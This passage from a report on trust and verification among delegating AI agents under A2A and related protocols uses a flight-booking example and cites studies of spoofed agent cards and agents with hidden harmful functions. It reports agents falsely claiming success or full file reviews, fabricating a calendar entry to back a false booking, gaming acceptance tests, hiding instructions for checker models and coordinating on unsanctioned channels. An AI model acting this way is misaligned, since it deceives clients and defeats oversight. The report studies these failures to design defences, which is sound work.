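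In a third test, Guirao Aguilera and colleagues took 60 of the benign real cards and made ten altered versions of each, one for every type of manipulation. GPT-5.5 caught 97.0% of the 600 altered cards and flagged one of the 60 originals (1.7%). This is the study's most favourable result, but 60 originals are too few to estimate reliably how often false alarms would occur in practice.

### Why most flagged cards could be honest

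About 9% of the real cards were untrustworthy by the study's labels. GPT-5.5 flagged 39 cards, of which 25 (64%) were untrustworthy. That percentage depends heavily on how common untrustworthy cards are.

Suppose that only 1% of cards are untrustworthy and that a client screens 10,000 of them. GPT-5.5 would catch about 89 of the 100 bad cards. It would also flag 5.0% of the 9,900 good ones, or 495. Of the 584 flagged cards, only about 15% would be untrustworthy:

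$$
P(\text{untrustworthy} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{0.893 \times 0.01}{0.893 \times 0.01 + 0.050 \times 0.99} \approx 0.15
$$

The exact value is uncertain because the 5.0% false-alarm rate comes from 14 false alarms among 282 cards. A true rate between about 3% and 8% would fit that result, so only 10% to 23% of flagged cards would be dishonest.

The judge is more useful for clearing cards. Of the 9,416 it passed, about 11 would be untrustworthy, so a card that passes has roughly a 0.1% chance of being bad, compared with 1% before the check. An assistant with several travel agents to choose from might reasonably skip any flagged card. The employee would lose little, but the 5% of honest businesses that are wrongly flagged could lose customers, especially if most clients use the same judge and so reject the same cards. A client could instead respond to a flag by asking for evidence or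 a person's opinion.

When bad cards are rare, a judge that catches fewer of them can be the better choice if it also raises fewer false alarms. At the same 1% rate, about 54% of the cards Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite flagged would be untrustworthy, because it hardly ever flagged a benign card. But it would miss 18 of the 100 bad ones. Whether false alarms or missed cards matter more depends on the job, since a bad travel agent could waste 600 euros and a bad payroll agent could do far more damage.

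### Copied cards and hidden functions

*A2ASECBENCH* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tested how a client chooses among cards without such a judge. In its test of copied cards, a model had to pick out the one genuine card from a set that also included ten altered copies. Five models from 2024 and 2025 failed in about 82% of cases on average, only slightly better than the 91% failure rate expected from random guessing. A signature is the natural remedy, provided the client already knows the genuine developer's key.

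It would not have helped in their other test of cards, where the card was genuine but left out harmful functions of the agent behind it. The researchers put one such agent into a group of honest ones that ran on the A2A project's sample software. The group never detected it in the travel, healthcare or finance tests. The group's score on ordinary travel tasks fell from 0.853 to 0.682, and its healthcare score fell from 0.872 to 0.595. This result shows that A2A itself doesn't prevent the problem, but the sample software exists to teach developers the protocol, and a well-defended commercial system might fare differently.

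The same weaknesses appeared when Li and colleagues repeated their tests on ANP, another agent protocol. Copied descriptions fooled the client in 98% of cases, and the agent with hidden functions again went undetected.

### How far the choice of protocol matters

These tests stop once the client accepts a false card or a hidden function. *Agent-Canary-Mas* (Liu, Gai and colleagues, 2026) also measured what happened next. It used 975 pairs of tasks, in each of which one participant behaved honestly in one run and abused something under its control in the other. In one finance task, a coordinator needs to know whether a batch of payments has approval, and a dishonest service rewrites its description so that the coordinator picks it as the source. The harm depends on whether the agent that handles payments then believes the answer or checks it against other records.

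The researchers ran the tasks over A2A, ANP and BCS. BCS is a system from Ant Group in which a central service keeps the directory and routes every message. Each cell below gives the range over three models. The "worked" figure is how often the abuse got past the protocol, and the "harm" figure is how often it then changed the outcome of the task.

| Abuse | A2A | ANP | BCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| False or confused identity | Worked 98–100%, harm 85–88% | Worked 78–98%, harm 60–100% | Worked 78–98%, harm 81–100% |
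| Misleading capabilities | Worked 97–100%, harm 81–83% | Worked 100%, harm 92–100% | Worked 91–100%, harm 87–100% |
| Messages sent to the wrong agent | Worked 97–100%, harm 73–75% | Worked 57–67%, harm 93–100% | Worked 48–67%, harm 100% |
| Content that claims unearned authority | Worked 98–100%, harm 89–92% | Worked 89–97%, harm 7–19% | Worked 79–100%, harm 48–99% |

Misleading capabilities nearly always worked and usually did harm on every protocol. The bottom row shows the largest difference between protocols. On ANP, agents received the content just as readily but seldom acted on it. Liu and colleagues suggest that later agents asked for evidence because ANP verifies the sender and the interface but gives no authority to what the sender returns. This explanation is uncertain, since A2A gives no authority to content either. The differences may partly reflect how the researchers connected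 their agents to each protocol. The same model also played the agents and judged some outcomes, so mistakes shared by both roles could go unnoticed.

The study makes a stronger case for checks after a client has accepted a card. It tested a program that checked, at each important step, whether the sender had the authority for what it was asking or asserting. On A2A finance tasks that involved misleading capabilities, the program reduced the abuse that got through from 93.5% to 46.8%. The share of that abuse that did harm fell from 80.9% to 20.9%, while completed pairs of tasks fell only slightly, from 98.0% to 96.7%. On BCS, the same kind of check reduced completion more, from 100% to 76.7%. A client can therefore accept a card as a description of an agent without treating that description as enough to authorize the agent's actions.

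### Other reasons to believe a card

An independent body can vouch for a developer's description. *Beyond DNS* (Raskar, Chari and colleagues, 2025) proposes this for NANDA, an index that would help agents find one another. Each index entry would link to a document called AgentFacts, which lists an agent's capabilities and addresses. Other organisations, such as companies, industry consortia or certification authorities, would sign individual claims in the document and could revoke their signatures within seconds. The paper notes that an ordinary web certificate proves only that someone owns a domain, not how an agent behaves.

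With AgentFacts, other agents would have to trust whoever signs developer B's claims, rather than developer B itself. If developer B pays for the certificate, the certifier has a reason to be lenient. A certifier's test can also go out of date, because A2A lets developer B replace the model behind its agent without telling anyone. Revoking the certificate quickly helps only after someone has noticed the change. Some claims are also much easier to certify than others. An airline could sign a statement that it pays the travel agent 5%, but to confirm that nobody pays the agent anything, a certifier would have to check developer B's accounts.

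Past clients and independent validators can also supply evidence, through public registries such as those in the ERC-8004 draft. Client reviews can reveal faults that clients notice, such as a missed deadline, but they are much worse at revealing a biased travel agent. If the employee pays 480 euros for a flight that suits her and never learns about one for 430, she will leave a good review. Anyone who can easily create identities can also write fake reviews, and these influenced some of the assistants in the simulated market described earlier. An honest new agent has no reviews. A validator may look more closely than a client, but its published findings have the same weakness as a certificate, because readers have to trust the validator.

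Feedback also has to reach the right agent. Liu and colleagues asked a model to identify which agent had caused the harm in each failed task. With the records that A2A normally keeps, the model scored 20 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missing a responsible agent and blaming an innocent one. When the researchers also kept evidence of which agent had chosen, received and used each message, it scored 100. If the travel agent had passed the job to a careless specialist, ordinary A2A records might lead a client to blame the wrong agent.

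A developer could put money behind its claims by depositing a sum that it loses if someone proves them false. This turns cheap talk into a statement that is expensive to make dishonestly. The deposit has to be large enough, however. Suppose developer B gains 24 euros on each booking by hiding its commission, and would lose a 1,000-euro deposit if anyone found out. If clients discover the truth in one booking out of 50, it expects to lose 20 euros per booking, so hiding the commission still pays. In general, with a gain $g$, a deposit $D$ and a probability of discovery $q$, a purely self-interested developer is honest only if

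$$
qD > g
$$

Deposits therefore work best for claims that clients can check, but those are the claims where clients need them least. Deposits also require someone to decide disputes, and they favour companies that can afford to lock money away.

Finally, the assistant could give the travel agent a trial task with a known answer, such as finding the cheapest flight on a route whose fares the assistant has already looked up. This tests behaviour directly and needs no third party. But an agent that recognises a trial can behave well until it gets a real job. The agents with hidden functions in *A2ASECBENCH* illustrate this danger, since harmful functions may activate only under certain conditions. Trials are also weaker evidence than they appear, because an agent that fails 14% of its jobs still has about a 5% chance of getting through 20 trials without a mistake. Most travellers could not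 justify 20 trial bookings for one flight, so trials make sense mainly for a firm that expects to send an agent many jobs, or for a catalogue that tests agents on behalf of many clients.

These methods fail in different ways, which is a reason to combine them. A signature from a known key identifies developer B, a certificate might cover the airlines it can book with, and a few trials can expose an incompetent agent. For the employee's single flight, a known signature and a low spending limit may be enough. None of the methods is good at detecting a small bias that leaves each client satisfied.

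### What a goal field would add

If A2A gave agent cards a field for an agent's standing goals, developer B would fill it in, so it would be another self-description. A signature would protect the field from alteration but, as with the skills, would not show that it was true. A language-model judge could compare the field with the rest of the card and would notice a conflict, such as a promise to find the lowest fare next to a stated preference for one airline, but it could not detect a preference that developer B had left out.

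A free-text goal field could even make cards riskier, because a client's language model would read more text written by a stranger. The sentence that made the cryptocurrency agent's card malicious would look natural in such a field. Clients would have to treat the field's contents as information about the agent and never as instructions.

A narrower field for commissions, in a fixed format, would be more useful. The airlines could confirm the figures, and if developer B signed a false entry, the employee could use it against developer B. Developer B could sign "Our goal is to put travellers first" without risk, because no booking record could prove it false.

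## Checking results against the declared outcome

The travel agent has marked the Lisbon task "completed" and returned a booking record for a flight that lands at 11:50 on Thursday, in economy, for 480 euros. The assistant can quickly check the arrival time against the 12:30 deadline, but it may never learn whether the travel agent passed over a better flight.

| Question | Who can answer it | What the check needs |
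|---|---|---|
| Does the booking exist? | The assistant | The booking reference and access to the airline's records |
| Does the flight land by 12:30, in the same cabin? | The assistant | The airline's record of the ticket |
| Did the trip cost at most 600 euros? | The assistant | The card statement, which may take days to show every fee |
| Did her other bookings change? | The assistant, for bookings it can see | A copy of her bookings from before the job |
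| Did the travel agent search every airline it claims to have searched? | Those airlines, or an auditor | Access to their logs or the travel agent's |
| Did the commission affect the choice? | An auditor | Many bookings and the commission rates |
| Was there a better flight? | Nobody, at a reasonable cost | Every fare on sale at the moment of booking |

Checking her other bookings takes little work, and it would have revealed the cancelled Friday flight even though nobody had thought to forbid the cancellation. But the check would happen only after the cancellation, and it would miss changes in systems the assistant cannot read, such as a hotel's.

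### How often agents wrongly claim success

*MCAIR* (2026) defines a false claim of success through two yes-or-no judgments. Let $\phi_{\text{exec}}$ be 1 if the record of the work shows that the agent completed the task as required, and let $\phi_{\text{report}}$ be 1 if its final report claims or strongly implies that it did. The report is unfaithful when

$$
\phi_{\text{report}} = 1 \quad\text{and}\quad \phi_{\text{exec}} = 0
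$$

An agent that fails and reports the failure is faithful under this definition. On A2A, the client sees only the agent's report, so it has to determine the actual outcome independently.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compared what customer-service agents told customers with what the database contained. Its 9,876 conversations came from tau2-bench, the successor to the benchmark that Cao and colleagues used, and covered eight model families, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Airline agents failed 393 of 1,797 tasks, and in 45% of those failures they told the customer that the job was done. Assuming they also reported every success, about 11% of their claims of success were false.

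In the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently, agents made false claims in only 3% of failures. This suggests that agents make fewer false claims when someone else can see the result, but Advani cautions that one such domain is not enough to establish the cause.

Newer models still overstate their work. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave twelve models five review jobs, such as deciding whether a payments service was ready for release. The files fitted within each model's context window, and the instructions put no pressure on the agents to hide anything. Even so, agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of 1,140 runs, although seeing a single distinctive line counted as opening a file. In 80.4% of these incomplete reviews, the agent either claimed to have read everything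 or did not mention the gap. Here are the results for five of the models, with 100 runs each:

| Model | Opened every file | Admitted a gap | Did not mention the gap | Falsely claimed a full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 |
| GLM-5.3 | 40 | 21 | 8 | 31 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22 | 3 | 31 | 44 |
| Grok-4.6 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 |

Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that opened every file. Requiring agents to delegate parts of the review to subagents raised coverage, but a large majority of the reviews that remained incomplete were still misleading. A travel agent's claim that it "compared all available fares" is similar, and the assistant has no transcript to check it against.

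An agent can also do most of the work and fail to deliver it. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed its work and reported "Done". It had pushed to the wrong place, so the request it was meant to update had not changed. The travel agent would fail in a similar way if it held a seat but never issued the ticket.

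### Tests and independent records

If the client declared its acceptance criteria before the work, a short program can apply them:

```python
def meets_outcome(booking, approved_cabins):
    return (
        booking.status == "ticketed"
        and booking.destination == "LIS"
        and booking.lands_at.date() == date(2026, 11, 19)
        and booking.lands_at.time() <= time(12, 30)
        and booking.total_eur <= 600
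        and booking.cabin in approved_cabins
    )
```

The list of approved cabins comes from the assistant's own messages with the employee. The test takes very little compute to run, and its result doesn't depend on how confident the travel agent sounds. But it checks only what its author thought of, and its result is only as reliable as the record it reads. If the travel agent supplies that record, the test only checks whether the agent's claims match each other.

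The assistant should therefore fetch the ticket from the airline and the price from the employee's card account. It needs permission to read both, which takes some setting up. Airlines also change schedules, so a booking that passes on Monday may fail on Wednesday.

Records that look independent may be based on the agent's own claim. In a test from *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), an agent said it could see a reservation page but had never taken the snapshot needed to see it. It then added two flights to a real calendar, with a reservation number and the status "confirmed", and told the user the booking was complete. Anyone who checked the calendar would have found an entry that matched the agent's claim because the agent had written it.

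### Repeating the work

To find out whether the travel agent ignored a better flight, the assistant could run the search again or pay a second travel agent to do it. Repetition is a less reliable check here than on ordinary software, which returns the same output for the same input, because fares change by the minute and a language-model agent may search differently each time. A cheaper flight that turns up an hour later is therefore weak evidence that the travel agent missed it. Repetition is also practical only for searches, because repeating a booking would mean buying a second ticket.

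Searching at the same moment as the travel agent removes the problem with fares but roughly doubles the cost. A firm with many trips could do this for a sample of them. Suppose a travel agent hides a cheaper suitable flight on one booking in five, and the firm repeats one search in ten. If a repeated search always exposes the trick, each booking has a 2% chance of revealing it, and the chance that the firm notices within $n$ bookings is

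$$
1 - 0.98^n
$$

The chance of detecting a biased agent is 87% after 100 bookings, but only 6% over a year for an employee who makes three trips. An employer or a travel association is therefore much better placed to detect the bias than any one traveller.

### A second agent as judge

The assistant could ask another language model to judge whether the job was done, including by criteria that no program can test. Advani tested how well five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, could tell false successes from real ones. Each judge's score was the probability that it would find a randomly chosen false success more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing scores 0.5. No judge scored above 0.65, even with the full task specification.

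The judges rated a conversation as more likely to be complete when it contained phrases that asserted success, whatever had happened in the database. A simple program that counted words and short phrases scored 0.83 on tasks outside its training data. For the same number of flagged conversations, such programs caught four to eight times as many false successes as the best judge. The programs were trained on conversations from agents that had no reason to evade detection, so a developer who wanted to deceive clients could probably train an agent to avoid the phrases they detect.

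Judges appear to do better with a narrower question. In the file-review study, Claude Opus 4.8 received a list of the files that the agent had not opened and only had to decide whether the report disclosed that they were unopened. An assistant should likewise give its judge the airline's record and ask whether the travel agent's report agrees with it. For a matter of taste, such as whether a hotel is "quiet", there may be no record to supply, and the judge must again assess how persuasive the report is.

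The remote agent can also hide instructions in its output to manipulate the model that checks it, which *Intelligent AI Delegation* lists as a threat. The paper considers paying several agents to check a result and rewarding those that agree with the majority. This makes it harder for one dishonest checker to decide the verdict, but checkers that all run on the same model may make the same mistake.

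### Logs, attested hardware and proofs

These methods produce evidence about how the remote agent did the work. A tamper-evident log links every entry to the one before it. If $e_i$ is the $i$-th entry and $H$ computes a hash, then

$$
h_i = H(h_{i-1}, e_i)
$$

Changing an early entry changes every later hash. If the travel agent sends the assistant the latest hash every few minutes, the assistant can detect any later change to the entries that hash covers. The travel agent can keep the entries private and show them to an auditor only in a dispute. Keeping such a log takes few resources, but the travel agent can still record false entries or leave actions out.

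Sharma and Shah point out that a log may record every call without showing which delegation each call belonged to. If the travel agent handles 40 trips at once, an entry for a cancelled Friday flight needs an identifier that links it to the Lisbon job. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that agents coordinated on an unsanctioned message board. Even a complete log of the official channel can therefore miss part of what agents tell one another.

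Attested hardware can show which program ran, using a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that can send a signed statement identifying the code inside it. Developer B could have an auditor inspect its travel agent, then prove to every client that the inspected version is the one running, without showing them the code. This would guard against silent replacement of the model, but the assistant would have to trust the hardware's maker and the auditor, and even an unmodified agent can make a bad choice.

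A cryptographic proof can show more when the computation is small. With a zero-knowledge proof, the travel agent could show that it chose the cheapest flight within the employee's limits from a list, without revealing the list. The proof would not show that the list was complete, so it would still be valid if the agent never queried the airline with the best fare. *Intelligent AI Delegation* predicts that such proofs will add delay and computing costs, and warns that poorer users could be unable to afford safety. It therefore proposes guaranteeing every user a minimum level of reliability and making some checks compulsory, for example in financial transactions.

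### Splitting a job until every part has a test

*Intelligent AI Delegation*, a February 2026 paper by three Google DeepMind researchers, proposes deciding how to check the result before work begins. Under its rule of contract-first decomposition, a client delegates only work it can verify. If a result would be too subjective, expensive or complex to verify, the client keeps splitting the job until every part has a test that someone can run.

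For the Lisbon trip, the assistant might split the work like this:

| Part | Test |
|---|---|
| List the flights that land by 12:30, with fares | Each airline's signed quote |
| Choose the cheapest one within her limits | A program that sorts the list |
| Hold the seat | The airline's record of the hold |
| Change the ticket | The airline's record of the ticket |

The choice of flight is now easy to verify, but only because the uncertainty has moved into the first part. Signed quotes show that the listed fares are real, but not that the list is complete. Splitting the task further does not help much. The assistant could require one search per airline, but it would then need to know which airlines to name, and it hired a travel agent partly because it did not know. Each split also takes away some of the travel agent's freedom, which makes declaring an outcome less useful. Even if every part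 passes its test, the whole job can still do harm, as when an agent cancels one booking to pay for another.

To put the rule into A2A, the paper suggests adding a verification policy to the task. With made-up values for the Lisbon trip, it might look like this:

```json
"verification_policy": {
  "mode": "strict",
  "artifacts": [
    {
      "type": "airline_ticket_record",
      "validator": "https://checker.example.org",
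      "signature_required": true
    }
  ],
  "escrow_trigger": true
}
```

The travel agent would have to supply a signed ticket record that the named checker accepts, and a neutral party would hold its payment until then. An agent that could not supply the record would have to decline the job at the start. This would replace A2A's current practice, in which a task counts as complete once the remote agent reports that it is.

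A request for quotes would come earlier still. The client announces the job, and interested agents answer with signed bids that state a price, a duration, a privacy guarantee, an expiry time and a deposit. In the paper's example, an agent bids 5 dollars in a digital currency and deposits 50 cents. If the bids named flights, the assistant could also compare the chosen flight with those in competing bids. However, every bidder learns about the trip, including those that don't get the job.

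While the agent works, a monitoring stream could report at one of four levels: whether the agent is running, changes to its broad plan, its written reasoning, or its full internal state. Reporting changes to the broad plan might have revealed in time that the agent was going to cancel the Friday flight. Reporting written reasoning or internal state conflicts with A2A's principle that remote agents don't expose their internal workings, and the paper itself notes that a model's written reasoning does not always match what happens inside the model.

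Under an "optimistic" payment rule, the remote agent would be paid unless the client put down a deposit and challenged the result within a fixed period. A panel of people or AI agents would decide any dispute that software could not settle. For a flight, the challenge period should run past the departure date, because some faults appear only at the airport. If the travel agent used a specialist, it would check the specialist's work and pass a signed statement to the assistant. The assistant would then depend on how carefully the travel agent had checked.

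The paper offers its new fields as illustrations and does not implement or test them. For now, developers have test programs, lookups in an airline's records, A2A's status updates, and AP2's signed mandates and receipts. Attested hardware and zero-knowledge proofs exist, but A2A has no standard place to attach their evidence, and AP2 has no built-in way to hold a payment until someone has verified the work.

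### Poor instructions and poor checks

How much would better checking help? The best-known evidence comes from Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, who studied seven frameworks for building teams of agents, running on models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The teams failed between 41% and 86.7% of the time, depending on the system. Six people read records of the work and identified 14 kinds of failure in three groups. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) quotes these shares:

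| Group | Share of failures | How it might look in the Lisbon example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification and system design | About 42% | Nobody tells the specialist about the cabin rule |
| Misalignment between agents | About 37% | The travel agent ignores the assistant's correction |
| Verification and termination | About 21% | An agent accepts a flight that lands at 12:45 |

Later versions of the study cover more than 1,600 records and give somewhat different shares, so published summaries differ. The models are also old, and each team worked for a single developer. The failure rates are therefore a poor guide to what a client should expect from a current travel agent.

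A perfect checker could prevent more than the fifth of failures that the shares suggest, because it could also catch a booking that went wrong through a misunderstanding between agents, provided its criteria were right. But if the client forgot the cabin rule when writing the request, it probably left the rule out of the test too. Cemri and colleagues found that many teams already had a checking agent whose checks were superficial. Adding a check against the overall objective improved task success by 15.6%, which supports declaring an outcome in a form that a checker can use.

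More recent studies find similar weaknesses. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a chain of agents that settled on a confident probability although the later agents had not checked whether the earlier ones had supplied any real evidence. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) collected failures from a system in everyday use. No automatic monitor noticed them, and people discovered them hours to months later. Benchmarks probably undercount such failures because their designers decide in advance what to test. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) recommends checking evidence, keeping disagreements between agents visible and having people review high-risk work.

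### Passing the tests and defeating their purpose

Even a well-run test can reward the wrong booking. Suppose the travel agent finds a 390-euro flight that lands at 12:25, with a 25-minute connection in Madrid. The booking passes every line of the program above, but the employee will probably miss the connection and her meeting. The agent might also keep the ticket price at 590 euros and charge a 60-euro service fee a week later. Or it might buy a refundable ticket, collect its payment once the test passes, and cancel the ticket the next day.

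An agent can do this without intending any harm. If its developer trained or instructed it to get bookings accepted, it will tend to find whatever the tests accept. Smyth and colleagues cite research suggesting that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for good results, can make models more sensitive to what they believe a grader rewards.

Constraints can close each of these gaps. The assistant can require an hour between flights, include later fees in the limit, and check the ticket again on the morning of departure. An action report can also expose tricks the client did not foresee. For example, "bought two separate tickets" would alert a careful reader to a risky connection. But the agent writes the report itself, so it may leave out a trick that breaks no listed constraint.

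Keeping some tests secret would make them harder to game, but it would be unfair to an honest travel agent, which could lose its payment for breaking a rule it had never seen. A reasonable compromise is to publish the requirement and keep the method of checking private. For example, the request could state that connections must be realistic without disclosing which delay statistics the assistant will consult. The two sides might disagree about what "realistic" means, so this approach needs someone who can settle disputes.

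The employee can also check the booking herself, and she would notice the 25-minute connection at once. Her approval is the only test that covers the requirements she forgot to write down. Armesto and Kolb propose that the more harm a mistaken action could do, the more confidence an agent needs before taking it. The assistant could apply this rule to save her attention for the bookings that need it.

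## Shared meaning between agents from different developers

A check on a booking is useful only if both agents understand the request in the same way. The test program in the Lisbon example compares the landing time with 12:30, and the travel agent may use the same comparison to choose flights. Suppose the employee meant that she must reach her client's office by 12:30 to have lunch before the 14:00 meeting. A flight that lands at 12:25 would then pass the test and still make her late, because the search and the test contain the same mistake.

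### Three levels of interoperability

At the first level of interoperability, messages arrive. At the second, they parse, which means that the receiver's software can separate a date from a price. At the third, both sides understand the same thing. Yuan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Message Passing*, call these the communication, syntactic and semantic layers. They compared 18 agent protocols and found that most handle the first two well and offer little for the third. These are some of their scores for the third:

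| Protocol | Clarifying a request | Keeping a shared context | Verifying an interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agora | Explicit support | Explicit support | Explicit support |
| A2A | Explicit support | Explicit support | Partial |
| ANP | Little or none | Explicit support | Explicit support |
| IBM's ACP | Little or none | Partial | Little or none |
| MCP | Little or none | Little or none | Little or none |

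A2A's high score for clarification is hard to reconcile with the survey's text, which names A2A among the protocols that do not specify how agents should negotiate meaning. Both judgments have some basis, because A2A has an "input required" state in which a remote agent can ask a question, but no rule about when it should ask. An agent that does not notice it has misread a request will not use this state.

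A2A's supporters also disagree about whether the protocol gives agents shared meaning. The Linux Foundation (2026) credited A2A with "a common semantic model" in its announcement marking the protocol's first anniversary. In the same announcement, Luca Muscariello, an engineer at Cisco, called A2A "the syntactic layer" and described richer semantics as still to be built.

The third level can be defined with the sets of acceptable final states used earlier for goals. Let $G_A$ be the bookings that the assistant would accept, and $G_B$ the bookings that the travel agent thinks the request allows. They understand the request in the same way if $G_A = G_B$. Otherwise, two kinds of error are possible:

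$$
G_B \setminus G_A \ \text{(unsuitable bookings it may make)}, \qquad G_A \setminus G_B \ \text{(suitable bookings it never offers)}
$$

Only flights on sale matter here. If Thursday's flights land at 09:10 and 15:20, every sensible reading of "arrive by 12:30" selects the first, so the two agents can interpret the phrase differently without harm.

### Different readings of the Lisbon request

The assistant and the travel agent could disagree about the request in several ways:

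| Phrase | What the assistant means | What the travel agent understands | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Arrive by 12:30" | At the client's office by 12:30 | The plane lands by 12:30 | It books a flight that lands at 12:25 |
| "Arrive by 12:30", with no time zone | 12:30 in Lisbon | 12:30 in Paris, where she departs, which is 11:30 in Lisbon | It never offers the flight that lands at 11:50 |
| "Same cabin" | Economy with the same right to change the ticket | Any economy seat | It books a ticket she cannot change |

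In all three cases the message arrives and parses, and the travel agent can honestly report the task as completed. The first and third mistakes show up in the booking, but the assistant cannot detect the second because it does not know which flights the travel agent ruled out.

Yuan and colleagues say a well-specified outcome would contain the goal state, the parts of a system that an agent may read or change, and a test of success. Values would have units and times would have time zones. This would prevent the mistake about Paris time, but the assistant would still have to state which event must happen by 12:30.

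### Fixed vocabularies and FIPA's lack of commercial success

One remedy is a fixed vocabulary, with one definition of each term for all developers to implement. Air travel already has some, such as airport codes, where `LIS` means Lisbon airport to every airline. A code also prevents the ambiguity in Yuan and colleagues' example, "Book a flight to Springfield", where Springfield could be in Illinois or Massachusetts. A code for economy would specify the cabin, but the vocabulary would also need terms for the fare conditions and a rule for airlines that divide their cabins differently.

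FIPA's standards relied on shared formal vocabularies, called ontologies. A FIPA message could name the ontology its content used, and both developers had to build that ontology into their agents. FIPA became a committee of the IEEE Computer Society in 2005, and free toolkits such as JADE implemented its language, but companies made little use of it. Yuan and colleagues blame the dependence on handcrafted ontologies, which made such languages hard to scale and awkward to connect to web services. Frameworks for the semantic web, a project to give web data formal meanings, had similar trouble.

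Incentives probably mattered as well. A travel company that adopted FIPA's language gained nothing until its partners adopted it too, while a company that published an ordinary web interface could start trading as soon as one partner wrote code for it. Also, as Singh argued, nobody could test from the outside whether an agent complied with definitions based on its beliefs.

Language models remove much of the labour of translating between vocabularies, because a model can read the definition of an unfamiliar term and relate it to an airline's own categories without a programmer writing the translation. If Petrova and colleagues are right that the main bottleneck was the limited reasoning of older agents, this ability is a large part of what FIPA lacked. But models don't create an incentive to adopt a standard or settle which interpretation counts when two parties disagree.

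Language models also make some misunderstandings harder to notice, because a model that meets an unknown term nearly always finds a plausible interpretation and continues. A conventional program has to stop or return an error. FIPA had a message type for this, "not-understood", which an agent sent when it could not interpret a message.

### Plain language read by models

Two language models trained on similar text will usually agree about what "economy" means. Marro, La Malfa and colleagues (2024), in *A Scalable Communication Protocol for Networks of Large Language Models*, argue that training gives models an implicit grasp of concepts that does not depend on how each model is built. They also warn that ordinary language can lead to errors, for example when one agent asks for a temperature in Fahrenheit and the other has a tool that returns Celsius.

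Small disagreements add up over a request. Suppose the assistant and the travel agent have a 95% chance of reading any one term alike, and the request contains six terms that matter. If the errors are independent, the chance that they agree on all six is

$$
0.95^6 \approx 0.74
$$

so about a quarter of requests would contain at least one misunderstanding. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, and many would do no harm because no available flight depends on them.

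An agent can ask about an unclear request, but it has to know when to ask. In the *AM-Bench* tests described earlier, agents seldom asked about unclear constraints. The assistant can avoid relying on the travel agent to ask by sending a few borderline cases with the request, such as "A flight that lands at 12:25 is too late" and "An economy ticket that she cannot change is not acceptable." These cases settle the meaning where the two readings differ, and a program can test them. However, the assistant has to think of the ambiguity first. The travel agent could help by returning its own borderline cases before it buys anything.

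Little direct evidence exists on how often agents from different developers misunderstand each other. The Stag Hunt pilot described earlier combined four different models, but the rules of the game fixed the meaning of "stag", leaving almost nothing to misread. A useful test would give the same few hundred travel requests to agents from several developers, have each agent mark which of ten flights satisfy each request, and measure how often the agents' lists match the list made by the person who wrote the request. Comparing the agents only with one another would not be enough, because they could all make the same mistake.

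### Vocabularies for one industry

An industry can define its own terms more precisely than a general protocol can, and advertising has done more of this than travel. Hindustan Times' *AI-to-AI communication could change how ads are bought and sold* describes the Ad Context Protocol (AdCP), launched in 2025, as a shared language for agents that buy and sell advertising space. AdCP supplies the terms and runs on top of MCP or A2A, which carry the messages.

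Jochen Schlosser, chief technology officer of the advertising technology company Adform, estimates that a shared standard could reduce the work of connecting to platforms that sell advertising space by at least 80% (Rijo, 2026, *Neither of ad tech's two AI agent protocols runs at scale*). He puts the work at 250 to 350 days with custom integrations and 50 days with a shared standard. He also says that neither of the industry's two AI agent protocols runs at scale yet.

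The second protocol is AAMP, from the standards body IAB Tech Lab. According to the Tech Lab's own comparison, AAMP and AdCP overlap on 13 functions (Rijo, 2026, *Rival agentic ad protocols overlap on 13 functions, IAB Tech Lab says*). Digiday's *IAB Tech Lab accelerates push to make agentic AI more practical* describes each competing approach as having "its own logic and taxonomy". Companies in the same industry can therefore end up having to support two vocabularies for the same work or translate between them.

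A shared vocabulary also covers only what its designers chose to define. According to a study by ADvendio, an advertising software company, cited in the Hindustan Times article, two agents can agree on a purchase while ignoring the agency's existing contract, negotiated prices and spending commitments. In the travel example, both agents could agree on "economy" and "12:30" and still book at the wrong price because they ignored a fare that the employee's firm had already negotiated with an airline.

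### Agents that agree a format as they go

Marro and colleagues designed Agora, a protocol that lets agents create a vocabulary when they need one. The design starts from a trade-off between handling many kinds of message, using little computation, and requiring little work from programmers. Plain language can handle many kinds of message, but every message needs a computationally intensive model call. A fixed banking interface uses little computation and is easy to implement, but it only works for banking.

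Agora uses protocol documents, which are plain-text descriptions of a message format and its meaning. In the Lisbon example, an exchange could go like this:

1. The assistant sends its request with the hash of a protocol document for rebooking flights.
2. The travel agent checks whether it already has a program for that hash. If so, the program handles the request without a language model.
3. If not, the travel agent's model reads the document and handles the request itself.
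4. If similar requests keep coming, the model writes a program to handle them from then on.
5. If the program fails, or the request is a one-off, the agents use plain language.

No central body has to approve the document or assign its identifier, and agents can pass documents on to other agents. Marro and colleagues tested the design with 100 agents and reported a roughly five-fold reduction in cost. That result does not show how often two agents understood a document in the same way.

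The hash proves that both agents refer to the same text, which would help in a dispute, but they may still read that text differently. If the document defines `arriveBy` as "the time by which the traveller must arrive", the travel agent's model may write a program that wrongly compares it with the landing time. The program would repeat the mistake in every later booking, so a few test bookings could expose it. Protocol documents would be safer if they included borderline test cases that any program must pass. A remote agent should also treat a stranger's document with the same suspicion as a stranger's agent card, since the agent's model will read the text and may write code from it.

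Michael Wooldridge, a co-author of the Agora paper, was an early critic of FIPA's definitions, which could not be checked. Agora's documents avoid this problem by describing messages and formats, which both sides can see, instead of what the sender believes.

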